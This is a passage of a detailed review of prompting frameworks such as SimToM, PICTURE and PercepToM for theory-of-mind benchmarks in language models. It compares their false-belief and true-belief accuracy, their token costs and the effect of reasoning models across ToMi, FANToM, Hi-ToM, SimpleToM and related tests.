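| GPT-4o | SimToM | 88.1 | 72.2 | 60.5 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | PICTURE | 90.5 | 91.1 | 89.1 | 89.8 |

SimToM raised GPT-3.5's score on false beliefs by 16 points, but its net gain was about 5 points once true beliefs were counted. PercepToM, which has the model label who perceived each event, gained 15 points on false beliefs and lost more than 10 on true ones, for a net gain of about 2. With GPT-4o, SimToM improved both scores, while PercepToM again improved one and lowered the other.

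PICTURE, which has the model state what the character doesn't know, also improved both models' scores on false and true beliefs. With GPT-4o, it beat SimToM by only 2.4 points on false beliefs but by nearly 29 on true ones. False-belief scores alone therefore exaggerate the benefit of the two filters and badly understate PICTURE's.

Jung and colleagues' results are more favorable to PercepToM. Across their five models, average accuracy on ToMi's true-belief questions was 69.4 percent for direct answering, 65.1 for chain of thought and 77.7 for PercepToM. Chain of thought raised Claude 3 Sonnet's false-belief score by 60 points but cut its true-belief score from 89.4 to 61.0 percent. PercepToM's average lead over chain of thought is under 5 points on false-belief questions alone and almost 9 when both kinds of question count equally.

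### The opposite bias in conversations

On FANToM's two-option questions, GPT-3.5 started with a strong bias the other way. Answering directly, it got 96.1 percent of Jeon and Lee's true-belief questions right but only 10.8 percent of the false-belief ones, so it nearly always chose the option in which the character had the information.

PICTURE corrected this bias and raised GPT-4o's false-belief score from 52.5 to 91.5 percent, but it lowered the true-belief score from 89.0 to 79.6 percent. A model that has listed everything a character missed may overlook that somebody told the character about it later. PercepToM scored 79.4 percent on false beliefs and 92.7 percent on true beliefs, so its mean is slightly higher than PICTURE's (86.1 against 85.6). PICTURE has the higher overall accuracy only because about 65 percent of these questions concern false beliefs.

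PercepToM's true-belief results look much worse under FANToM's set:ALL rule, which credits a set only if every answer in it is correct. With PercepToM, GPT-4o completed 56.6 percent of Jung and colleagues' false-belief sets but only 11.7 percent of the true-belief sets, compared with 15.3 percent of the true-belief sets with chain of thought. Correct perceiver labels did not help, so labelling errors can't be the reason. GPT-4o did well on the two-option questions, so the low score probably comes from the other question types, such as listing everyone who knows a fact.

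### What the rules say

SimToM's prompt for ToMi contains three rules, and PICTURE's prompt repeats them:

1. Characters know about everything they do themselves.
2. Characters in a room know about everything else that happens there, including who comes and goes, where objects are and whether anyone moves them.
3. Characters who leave a room no longer know about events there, though they can come back.

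PICTURE's prompt for FANToM has the same rules with "utterance" in place of "event". The ordinary direct and chain-of-thought prompts contain none of this.

Wilf and colleagues tested the effect of adding the rules to those prompts as well. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores on ToMi, in percent. The last column covers questions about where an object really is or was at the start.

| Version | False belief | True belief | Mean | Fact and memory |
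|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.25 | 54.25 | 60.75 | 100 |
| Direct answer with rules | 71.5 | 48.25 | 59.9 | 94.5 |
| Chain of thought | 34.0 | 77.5 | 55.75 | 97.5 |
| Chain of thought with rules | 78.75 | 48.0 | 63.4 | 79.5 |
| SimToM | 81.0 | 51.0 | 66.0 | 100 |
| SimToM with worked examples | 85.5 | 62.75 | 74.1 | 100 |

SimToM beat plain chain of thought by 47 points on false beliefs. Adding the rules for how ToMi's rooms work to the chain-of-thought prompt narrowed that gap to about 2 points, but its true-belief score fell by almost 30 points, to slightly below SimToM's. Most of the apparent benefit of filtering could therefore come from giving the model these rules.

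The rules changed the overall scores only slightly, from 68.6 to 66.8 percent for direct answering and from 64.1 to 66.6 percent for chain of thought, because a large gain on false beliefs nearly cancelled out a large loss on true ones. Wilf and colleagues conclude from the similar overall scores that the rules do not inflate SimToM's lead. Jeon and Lee draw the same conclusion, but their scores for these two prompts are identical to those of Wilf and colleagues, so they add no independent evidence.

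They also tested the rules with Plan-and-Solve, where GPT-3.5's false-belief score rose only from 59.2 to 61.7 percent. In their rerun, chain of thought without rules scored 55.3 percent on false beliefs, not 34.0, which would roughly halve the effect of adding the rules. These tests, all on GPT-3.5, show that rules can produce a gain as large as SimToM's, but not that they always do.

The filter still helps. SimToM's mean score was 2.6 points higher than that of chain of thought with rules, and it answered every question of fact and memory correctly, while chain of thought with rules got a fifth of them wrong. Worked examples of filtering raised SimToM's true-belief score by almost 12 points, so bad filtering must have caused some of the loss on true-belief questions.

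The wording of the third rule may be part of the problem. "No longer know about any events" could mean that people who leave a room miss what happens next, or that they forget what they saw there. In one ToMi story, Emma and Alexander are in a lounge with some peas in a crate. Alexander moves the peas to a bathtub (event 4), and Emma leaves afterward (event 6). When asked where Emma thinks Alexander will look, GPT-3.5 with PICTURE chose the crate, wrongly stating that Emma did not know about the move because she had left before it happened.

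### Are the prompts tailored to the benchmarks?

Jung and colleagues criticize SimToM for relying on instructions tailored to each benchmark, and this criticism applies to these rules as well as to the BigToM prompt. Wilf and colleagues say they changed their prompts as little as possible, citing an argument that excessive prompt-tuning makes tests of theory of mind unfair. Yet they describe the rules as an account of ToMi's "quirks", which largely concedes that the rules are tailored to that benchmark.

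Supplying such rules is reasonable because a model can hardly be expected to guess that everyone in a room sees everything, and Gandhi and colleagues criticise ToMi for not making clear what each character can perceive. But a comparison is unfair when one method gets the rules and the methods it is compared with don't. The ToMi rows with added rules partly correct this. Neither Wilf and colleagues nor Jeon and Lee report a comparison with added rules for BigToM.

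### Why SymbolicToM loses almost nothing

SymbolicToM, which tracks beliefs in a separate program, scored between 99.7 and 100 percent on ToMi's true-belief questions with all five models that Jung and colleagues tested. PercepToM scored between 66.0 and 98.7 percent on the same questions, even with correct labels. Jung and colleagues suggest that the scores differ because SymbolicToM rewrites belief questions as questions of fact and PercepToM doesn't.

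Rewriting can't be the whole explanation, since Claude 3 Sonnet reached 98.7 percent without it. The other four models did better with the full labelled story than with the perceived context alone, by 9.5 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 13.7 for Mixtral. The question was worded the same way in both conditions, so something about the input must also have mattered.

One likely cause is that SymbolicToM discards more of the story. Once a character sees a fact change, SymbolicToM drops the sentence that stated the old fact. Suppose Alice watches Bob move the celery from the basket to the box. SymbolicToM's text for Alice no longer places the celery in the basket, while PercepToM's text includes both the original location and the move. A model biased toward false-belief answers can still choose the basket when given PercepToM's text.

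Rewriting the question probably matters more for second-order questions. Even with a correct extract of what Emma saw, the model must still work out what she thinks Alexander knows. Asking "Where are the peas?" instead removes that step. Giving models PercepToM's extracts with rewritten questions would show how much each difference contributes, but Jung and colleagues did not report this test.

### Ambiguous stories

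Some of the lost points might be due to the ambiguity that Sclar and colleagues found in ToMi's original stories, where readers sometimes had to guess which room a container was in. The story about Emma has this problem because few lounges contain a bathtub. A reader could reasonably suppose that Alexander carried the peas to another room and that Emma didn't see where he put them.

Wilf et al. and Jung et al. used corrected versions of ToMi that state where each container is. Jeon and Lee took their questions from Wilf et al., but the stories printed in their paper, including Emma's, lack those sentences. Jeon and Lee may have shortened the stories for publication. If the models also saw the stories without those sentences, the ambiguity could have lowered their true-belief scores, although GPT-3.5's explanation cited the timing of Emma's exit and never mentioned the bathtub's location.

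With Wilf and colleagues' human-filtered ToMi stories, GPT-3.5 scored 96 percent on false-belief questions and 82 percent overall. If it answered every fact and memory question correctly and the mix of questions was the same as in the main test, its true-belief score was only about 59 percent. The same calculation for BigToM gives 100 percent. This suggests that something about ToMi's true-belief questions was hard for GPT-3.5 even with human filtering.

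Ambiguity is unlikely to be the main reason for the true-belief errors. Claude 3 Sonnet's near-perfect score shows that a model can find the expected answers in the corrected stories. GPT-3.5 also did worse than guessing on second-order true beliefs, scoring 37.5 percent with SimToM and 30.5 percent with chain of thought and rules. GPT-4 scored 39.0 percent on them with chain of thought, compared with 82.0 percent when it answered directly. Scores that far below 50 percent suggest that the models tended to choose the old location, as they would if they wrongly treated someone as having missed the move.

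### BigToM's stricter rule

Gandhi and colleagues' rule for BigToM guards against this bias by crediting a false-belief answer only if the model also gets the true-belief version right. When the story stated the character's initial belief, GPT-3.5 answered 95 percent of the false-belief questions about beliefs correctly but only 35 percent of the true-belief versions. It had mostly repeated the belief it had just read. Its balanced accuracy would be 65 percent, but it got both versions right for only 31 percent of the stories. A model that always named the original state would score 50 percent on balanced accuracy and zero under the paired rule.

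Wilf and colleagues did not report paired scores, but their averages set limits on them. If *F* and *T* are the shares of false-belief and true-belief questions that a model gets right, the share of pairs *J* must satisfy

$$\max(0,\ F + T - 1) \le J \le \min(F, T).$$

If we apply this separately to questions about beliefs and actions, then average the results, GPT-3.5's paired score on BigToM is between 33 and 41 percent with direct answering, between 52 and 56 percent with chain of thought, and between 63 and 71 percent with SimToM. SimToM's lowest possible score is above chain of thought's highest, so its gain holds under the stricter rule. PICTURE scores higher still, between 81 and 86 percent, based on the breakdown in Jeon and Lee's appendix.

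For the smaller Llama 2 model, SimToM raised the false-belief score from 47.5 to 70.5 percent but lowered the true-belief score from 59.75 to 44.0. Its paired score could be anywhere from 14.5 to 44 percent with SimToM and from 7 to 46.5 percent without it, so the published averages can't show whether SimToM helped that model.

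## What filtering adds to the models of 2026

Most of the evidence for filtering comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. When Lei and colleagues tested RecToM in June 2026, they also ran SimToM, TimeToM and plain chain-of-thought prompting on four newer models. The table shows overall accuracy in percent on 400 BigToM questions, 400 Hi-ToM questions and 324 FANToM questions.

| Benchmark | Model | Chain of thought | SimToM | TimeToM |
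|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | GPT-5.4 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| BigToM | Gemini-3-Flash | 98.8 | 98.0 | 92.5 |
| BigToM | Qwen3.5-27B | 96.3 | 94.8 | 91.0 |
| BigToM | Gemma-4-26B | 93.3 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| Hi-ToM | GPT-5.4 | 77.8 | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Hi-ToM | Gemini-3-Flash | 92.3 | 91.3 | 87.8 |
| Hi-ToM | Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5 | 90.8 | 85.3 |
| Hi-ToM | Gemma-4-26B | 76.0 | 83.8 | 70.3 |
| FANToM | GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 93.2 | 92.3 |
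| FANToM | Gemini-3-Flash | 83.0 | 85.5 | 82.1 |
| FANToM | Qwen3.5-27B | 81.5 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| FANToM | Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 75.3 | 77.8 |

A filter can fix almost nothing on BigToM, because with chain of thought no model got more than three of the 200 false-belief questions wrong. SimToM lowered all four false-belief scores by 1 to 2.5 points. Gemma-4's true-belief score fell more, from 88.0 percent to 78.5 with SimToM and 69.0 with TimeToM.

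SimToM raised GPT-5.4's score on Hi-ToM by 12 points and Gemma-4's by almost 8. Qwen3.5's score changed by a single question, and Gemini-3-Flash's fell slightly. GPT-5.4 gained most on second-order questions, where its score rose from 60.0 to 88.8 percent. TimeToM helped GPT-5.4 about as much as SimToM did but lowered the other three models' scores by 4.5 to 6 points.

SimToM helped every model on only one of the three benchmarks, FANToM. The gains there range from 2.5 to 6.5 points, and the smallest, Gemini's, amounts to eight questions. Part of the benefit may come from shortening the conversation. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) reports that extra descriptive text can lead even models that reason at length to "talk themselves into confusion".

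### Why filtering hurts on simple Hi-ToM questions

SimToM lowered the scores of three of the four models on Hi-ToM's 80 first-order questions, and TimeToM lowered the same three models' scores by more than 20 points. These questions ought to suit a filter best, because they involve only one person's belief.

| Model | Chain of thought | SimToM | TimeToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.8 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
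| Gemini-3-Flash | 100.0 | 91.3 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0 | 87.5 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 93.8 | 91.3 | 70.0 |

Gemma-4's loss with SimToM is only two questions and could easily be chance. Gemini's loss is seven questions, all of which it had answered correctly with chain of thought. The TimeToM losses of 17 to 20 questions are too large to attribute to chance.

A likely cause is that characters in half of Hi-ToM's stories make claims about where things are. Suppose Jack leaves the kitchen, Hannah leaves later, and she then tells him that the carrot is in the blue box. Under Hi-ToM's rules, Jack believes her because she left after he did. But a filter that keeps only what Jack witnessed will delete her exit, since he was already gone. The model then gets Hannah's claim without the information needed to determine whether Jack believes it.

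This problem should affect TimeToM more than SimToM, because TimeToM drops all entries and exits on first-order questions. RecToM avoids the problem by treating every entry and exit as visible to everyone, and it scored 100 percent on these questions with all four models.

Two other methods that track beliefs also did worse than chain of thought on Hi-ToM. SymbolicToM scored 69.8 percent with GPT-5.4 and 78.0 with Qwen3.5. AutoToM, which builds a probabilistic model of a character's mind and refines it when the result is uncertain, scored 73.8 and 88.0. Lei and colleagues blame both results mainly on the methods' trouble handling communication between characters.

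The results on FANToM fit this explanation too. Its characters don't try to deceive each other, and SimToM raised all four first-order scores there, Qwen3.5's by 11 points. GPT-5.4's results fit less well, since neither filter lowered its score on Hi-ToM's first-order questions. Comparing Hi-ToM's stories with and without claims would settle whether the explanation is right, but Lei and colleagues don't report the two groups separately.

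### Was the baseline allowed to reason?

All four models can reason at length before they answer. Users can turn this reasoning on or off or, with some models, choose how much to allow. If the chain-of-thought baseline ran with little or no reasoning of this kind, the frameworks would look more useful than they are.

Lei and colleagues say they used the default reasoning levels for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, which they give as "medium" and "high". Google confirms "high" for the preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives the default for GPT-5.4 as "none". If Lei and colleagues set the level to "medium" themselves, the baseline was reasonable. If they left it unset, GPT-5.4 did only the reasoning that the prompt asked it to write out.

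They don't say whether the other two models were reasoning. Users have to switch reasoning on for Gemma-4, according to Google's *Thinking-Modus in Gemma*, while it is on by default for Qwen3.5, according to LM Studio's *The 27B dense version of the Qwen3.5 model series*. The next table lists these defaults alongside how many points SimToM added to the chain-of-thought score.

| Model | Reasoning by default | Gain on Hi-ToM | Gain on FANToM |
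|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Off | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | On (high) | −1.0 | 2.5 |

On Hi-ToM, only the two models that don't reason by default gained from filtering, as one would expect if SimToM mostly makes up for missing reasoning. With four models, this could be a coincidence, and the services that Lei and colleagues used to run the open models may have had different defaults. On FANToM, Qwen3.5, which reasons by default, gained nearly as much as GPT-5.4, so reasoning doesn't seem to make the filter redundant there.

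Lei and colleagues varied the reasoning level only for RecToM, which hardly needed the extra reasoning. They ran chain of thought and SimToM at a single level. GPT-5.4's chain-of-thought score with reasoning set to "high" is the missing number that would most help anyone deciding whether to use a filter.

### What the extra tokens buy

A framework's extra steps make it slower and more expensive to run. The table shows the average number of tokens per question, in thousands. The figures in brackets show the gain in accuracy over chain of thought, in percentage points per extra thousand tokens. Lei and colleagues report these figures only for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash.

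| Model | Method | Hi-ToM | BigToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Chain of thought | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | SimToM | 2.3 (7.3) | 0.5 (0.0) | 4.0 (1.7) |
| GPT-5.4 | TimeToM | 3.0 (5.4) | 1.1 (−1.5) | 5.4 (1.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | RecToM | 6.6 (3.8) | 3.4 (0.2) | 8.7 (1.2) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Chain of thought | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | SimToM | 3.7 (−0.4) | 1.2 (−1.0) | 5.7 (0.5) |
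| Gemini-3-Flash | TimeToM | 7.5 (−0.7) | 3.0 (−2.4) | 9.4 (−0.1) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | RecToM | 9.4 (0.7) | 4.8 (0.1) | 10.2 (0.9) |

With GPT-5.4 on Hi-ToM, SimToM gains the most accuracy per extra token. It uses about four times as many tokens as chain of thought and answers 12 more questions in a hundred correctly. RecToM uses another 4,300 tokens and scores about 10 points higher than SimToM, a gain of roughly 2.4 points per thousand extra tokens. With Gemini, TimeToM uses more tokens than chain of thought and does worse on all three benchmarks.

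A single question costs little. OpenAI lists *GPT-5.4* at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Lei and colleagues don't separate input from output tokens, so the cost of a thousand Hi-ToM questions could be anywhere from $1.50 to $9 with chain of thought, and from $16.50 to $99 with RecToM.

These ratios compare each framework with a baseline that uses little compute. A fairer comparison would give chain of thought the same number of tokens as the framework, either for longer reasoning or for several attempts and a vote. Self-consistency, which uses such a vote, did not improve GPT-3.5's performance on ToMi, but that result is weak evidence about a model that is right three quarters of the time.

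### Whether reasoning models are more robust

Companies train "reasoning models" by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) examines whether this reasoning makes models better at these tasks. The paper reports psychological tests of four reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini) and of Claude with its reasoning turned off, which allows the most direct comparison.

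The grading covered explanations as well as answers. A model got two points if both were right, and one if its reasoning was nearly right or if it corrected itself when asked why. The scores below are Claude's, as a share of the available points.

| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, first- and second-order | 100% | 100% |
| Strange Stories (lies, jokes, sarcasm, bluffs) | 95% | 95% |
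| Imposing Memory (nested thoughts and plain facts) | 100% | 92% |
| Altered versions of standard stories | 71% | 50% |

Reasoning made no difference on the familiar tests and helped most on the stories written to trip models up. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust, in that they find the right answer more reliably, but don't have a new kind of ability. Claude without reasoning sometimes gave a wrong answer and corrected it as soon as they asked why, which supports this reading.

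The evidence is thin, though. The altered stories supplied only 14 questions, so the gap between 71 and 50 percent amounts to three questions. The models also received somewhat different prompts. And Claude with reasoning turned off was still trained to reason, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

Their reading of Claude's reasoning is more relevant to filtering. In one story, Ama saves a lunch seat for Abi, who has gone home sick. Without being told to consider what Ama knew, Claude listed the events in order and noted that she didn't know Abi had left because she had been in a rehearsal all morning. This is close to what PICTURE requires, and a model that does it unprompted needs such a framework less.

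Longer reasoning can also replace one kind of error with another. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores from the thought-tracing experiments on paraphrased ToMi stories, which include OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini at three levels of effort:

| Effort | False belief | True belief | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| Medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| High | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

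o3-mini's false-belief score rose from mediocre to nearly perfect only because the model became more likely to answer that people had missed things. Filtering out unseen events wouldn't correct this, because it doesn't help with questions about events that the character saw. The larger o1 didn't show this trade-off. With more reasoning effort, its true-belief score rose from 37 to 49 percent, while its false-belief score stayed above 95.

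### Evidence that reasoning can hurt

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models on three benchmarks and found no consistent advantage for reasoning models. On Hi-ToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 74.7 percent and the non-reasoning GPT-4o scored 60.7, but DeepSeek R1 scored 54.9 and its non-reasoning counterpart, V3, scored 69.4. Reasoning helped the larger of two Qwen3 models and hurt the smaller one. Raising o3's reasoning effort lowered its Hi-ToM score from 83.8 percent at the lowest setting to 69.3 at the highest.

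Gong and colleagues attribute this to a collapse that sets in when a model thinks for too long about a hard question, but their output limit may explain it instead. They limited output to 2,048 tokens (about 8,000 characters of English) wherever a model allowed it, and R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. Many of these answers could have been cut off. If the limit also applied to o3, more effort would have left less room for its answer.

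Stopping the smaller Qwen3 model after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and making it answer raised its score from 48.1 to 70.6 percent. This result fits both explanations, so concluding that reasoning harms theory-of-mind performance would require a rerun without the limit.

Gong and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and found mistakes that the filtering frameworks try to prevent. Models updated a character's belief after an event that the character had left too early to see, or treated a claim about an object's location as a fact. Reasoning models can still make these mistakes, even if they make fewer of them.

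### Later models

Lei and colleagues' four models are no longer the strongest available. There appear to be no published tests of SimToM on GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. The nearest evidence is You and colleagues' HopToM test, whose four models included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In that test, TimeToM did no better overall than chain of thought.

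## Tests beyond the standard stories

Filtering only works if the text contains more than the character knows. The narrator in ToMi's stories reports every move and where everyone is, so a method can recover a character's viewpoint by deleting the sentences about events the character didn't perceive. Everyday writing is rarely so complete. A blog post, for example, gives one person's account and leaves out what everyone else was thinking.

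Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on text like this, using 30 hand-picked questions from CosmosQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions about everyday situations. In one post, the writer wonders why a romantic interest hasn't replied to a message. SimToM's perspective prompt normally removes information, but here GPT-3.5 added some, suggesting that the other person wasn't fully invested in the relationship yet or was busy with schoolwork. Schoolwork was the key to the right answer, though the post mentioned studying only in passing.

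The perspectives the model inferred were often flawed. Some of its additions led to wrong inferences, and in one case it wrote a detailed perspective based on a premise that appeared nowhere in the question. Readers can't check an inferred viewpoint against the original text as they can a filtered story, in which every sentence should come from the original. Wilf and colleagues judged the outputs by reading them and reported no accuracy score, so the trial can't show whether SimToM helped overall.

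### Altered false-belief stories

A small change to a standard story can change the right answer. If Esther finds an opaque bag of sweets labelled "vegetables", she will believe it contains vegetables. If the bag is transparent, she can see the sweets and will believe it contains sweets. A model that has only learned that labels mislead people in such stories will answer "vegetables" both times.

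Tomer Ullman used changes like this one in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), after another researcher reported that language models matched nine-year-olds on the standard versions. *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* (Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues, 2026) added five kinds of alteration to Ullman's five, with 1,088 questions based on seven scenarios. It tested six open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3 70B. The table shows average accuracy on the false-belief questions, in percent.

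| Version of the story | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2 | 89.6 |
| The container is transparent | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| A preposition changes, such as "in" to "on" | 32.9 | 24.2 |
| The character can't understand the label | 35.4 | 27.1 |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 45.9 | 50.4 |
| The question is about another character | 71.5 | 77.1 |
| The object changes by itself | 55.7 | 43.6 |
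| The story includes irrelevant details | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| The character can infer the answer from a past pattern | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| A known trickster gives false information | 36.1 | 61.1 |
| The character can infer the answer from someone's feelings | 37.6 | 25.5 |

Llama 3 70B answered every unaltered question correctly but got only 42.9 percent right when the container was transparent and 20 percent when a preposition changed. The individual scores move in steps of about 7 to 12 points, which means each is based on only 8 to 14 questions. The large drops are still convincing, but small differences between rows are not.

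The chain-of-thought prompt was unusual in making the model write down the character's belief after every sentence, much as Discrete World Models does after each chunk of a story. The prompt raised accuracy on the unaltered stories by 22 points but lowered it on four of the ten altered versions. Writing out beliefs at every step doesn't help much if the model misjudges what the character can see or work out.

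Nickel and colleagues suggest trying SimToM on their stories, but they didn't test a filter themselves. It would probably help with some of the stories. For example, if Esther can't read the label, a good filter would delete what is written on it.

In other stories, deleting what the character did not perceive is not enough. In one, Esther has told her parents that she loves chocolate truffles and no other sweets, not even licorice. They give her a closed box, and she can tell by shaking it that it contains small pieces, like truffles or licorice. Their card says they are sure she will like the present. The box contains licorice, but Esther should expect truffles. A perfect filter would remove the sentence about the real contents, but the rest of the story mentions both sweets, so the model would still have to infer which one she expects. Filtering could even introduce errors when an object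 changes by itself. If a character knows that the change will happen but does not see it, a rule that keeps only witnessed events could lead the model to attribute an outdated belief to her.

These scores probably understate what current models can do. Nickel and colleagues left out reasoning models, which de Haan and colleagues found to be more robust to altered stories.

### From a belief to behaviour

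Even a model that correctly identifies what someone knows may not use that information to predict what they will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary probably knows about the mold, whether she will pay for the can or report the mold, and whether paying was reasonable. The story doesn't state that Mary didn't see the mold, so the model has to infer this from the fact that people can't see into a closed can.

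*SimpleToM* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, with results for 21 models. These are the scores for six of them, in percent. Guessing would score 50 on every question type.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
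| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-5 almost always answered correctly that the person was unaware of the problem, yet it called their behaviour unreasonable 60 percent of the time. Scores so far below 50 suggest that models judge people by the facts in the story instead of by what those people could have known. This closely resembles a reality error, even though the models answer the awareness question correctly.

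Gu and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. In one, they prompted models to reason step by step. In another, they included the model's own answer to the awareness question in the prompt.

| Model | Question | No help | Chain of thought | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Behaviour | 49.5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | Judgement | 15.3 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Behaviour | 58.2 | 57.2 | 89.5 |
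| Llama 3.1 405B | Judgement | 10.0 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Behaviour | 67.0 | 77.2 | 96.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judgement | 24.9 | 39.4 | 84.1 |

The reminder works much like PICTURE, because it states what Mary doesn't know and leaves the mention of the mold in the prompt. It raised all three models' behaviour scores above 80 percent, but only Claude did well on judgement. Chain of thought helped less, partly because the models could reason without considering the person's viewpoint. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her walk past. GPT-4o reasoned at length about how dangerous the snake was and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control.

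None of these interventions removes the mold from the story. A correct filter would leave only Mary, a can and a cashier, and the model would have little reason to predict anything except that she pays. However, PercepToM's usual rule would count Mary as perceiving the mold because she is holding the can. Filtering by the model's own answer to the awareness question looks more promising, since that answer is nearly always right.

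In every SimpleToM story the person is unaware of the key fact, so a good result would still need a true-belief control, such as stories in which Mary has opened the can.

### Listing every belief

A model can also answer correctly and still be wrong about what the characters know. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asks models to list the facts of a story and each character's beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. In a separate task, models label each belief in a supplied list in seven ways. One label, knowledge access, records whether information is private, shared or public. The 895 stories include hints, persuasion and social blunders as well as false beliefs.

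Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at listing beliefs, with an F1 score of 61.6. Models were better at listing facts from the story than at working out which character believed what. Labelling knowledge access was also difficult, with accuracy between 56 and 75 percent across ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the order of a belief correctly 96.2 percent of the time but knowledge access only 66.9 percent of the time.

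Perception inference looks harder in OmniToM than in Jung and colleagues' tests on ToMi and FANToM. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one plausible reason is that people in OmniToM's stories also learn things from hints, memory and inference, which a list of who was in the room would not capture.

The listing scores are imprecise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and they scored only 72.9 when the researchers compared them with human-written lists for 21 stories. GPT-5 judged which beliefs matched. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced it as judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

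Models that listed beliefs well did not always answer questions well. Gemma-3 27B came second of nine models at listing beliefs but last at answering questions about the same stories, with 54 percent. Bawatneh and colleagues also found models that answered every question about a story correctly while crediting an absent character with knowledge of what had happened. RecToM makes a similar mistake with people who join a FANToM conversation late, but here the mistake did not lead to wrong answers.

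In their main experiments, Bawatneh and colleagues tested models without a filter or belief tracker. The results suggest that a method that uses one would struggle with its first step on these stories, and that its final answers might not reveal the problem.

### Lines of sight

What people perceive in a physical space depends on which way they are facing. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (Zhou and Kong, 2026) tests a framework that accounts for this. The illusion in the title is the assumption that everyone has the same all-round view of a scene. The system receives video and sound from a camera that one person, A, is wearing. It must give the direction in which another person, B, believes A to be, such as "front-left".

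The framework has two stages, like the text-based ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro watches the video and notes which way B is facing, whether B is visible and where nearby landmarks are. DeepSeek-V4-Flash receives these notes and determines whether B can see A. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the direction B is facing and the direction of A, and $\Phi$ is the width of B's field of view, then A is in view when

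$$|\alpha| \le \frac{\Phi}{2}.$$

B has a 120-degree field of view, so it can see A up to 60 degrees to either side. If A is in view, the model works out the direction by rotating the scene to B's viewpoint. If not, the model has to rely on sound and how A has moved.

At best, the framework answered 50.7 percent of questions correctly, compared with 34.4 percent when Gemini answered directly from the same kind of video. (The paper's abstract gives the baseline as 42 percent, which doesn't match its results table.) The questions offer three or four directions to choose from, so the baseline was little better than guessing. The difference was largest when neither person could see the other, with the framework at 47.7 percent and the baseline at 21.2 percent.

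It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from modelling what B perceives, because the framework also uses a second language model and gives it structured notes, and the baseline has neither. A fairer comparison would give DeepSeek the same notes without the instructions about B's field of view.

Zhou and Kong's figures don't support their claim that part of the gain comes from the switch from sight to sound. Leaving out the sound raised overall accuracy from 50.0 to 50.7 percent. When neither person could see the other, including sound raised accuracy by less than one point, so it can't explain a lead of 26 points.

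The first stage is again a weak point. Gemini identified which way B was facing only 59.7 percent of the time from the video alone, and adding sound lowered this to 50.9 percent. The correct answers come from an existing dataset of first-order spatial questions, so the test seems to measure mainly whether a system can convert one person's view into another's, which doesn't require B to be mistaken about anything.

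### Models that have to act

In the tests so far, the model observes people from outside, but *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) made it a player in a text-based game. Players see objects go into containers but miss whatever happens while they are out of the room. At the end of a turn, the game announces who will have to name the contents of one container. The model can tell another player something, ask for information or pass. A correct answer earns that player's team one point, and telling or asking takes away half a point.

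In one scenario, the model's teammate B puts an apple in a bag and leaves. An opponent then moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. The model should tell B about the ball if B has to name what is in the bag. Telling B would lose half a point unnecessarily if B had seen the swap. The game therefore has the true-belief control that SimpleToM lacks, and a model that always chooses the same action in the main tasks scores 50 percent.

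Ackerman tested 28 models. Without written reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some newer ones matched human players at judging what others knew. When models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect on every task.

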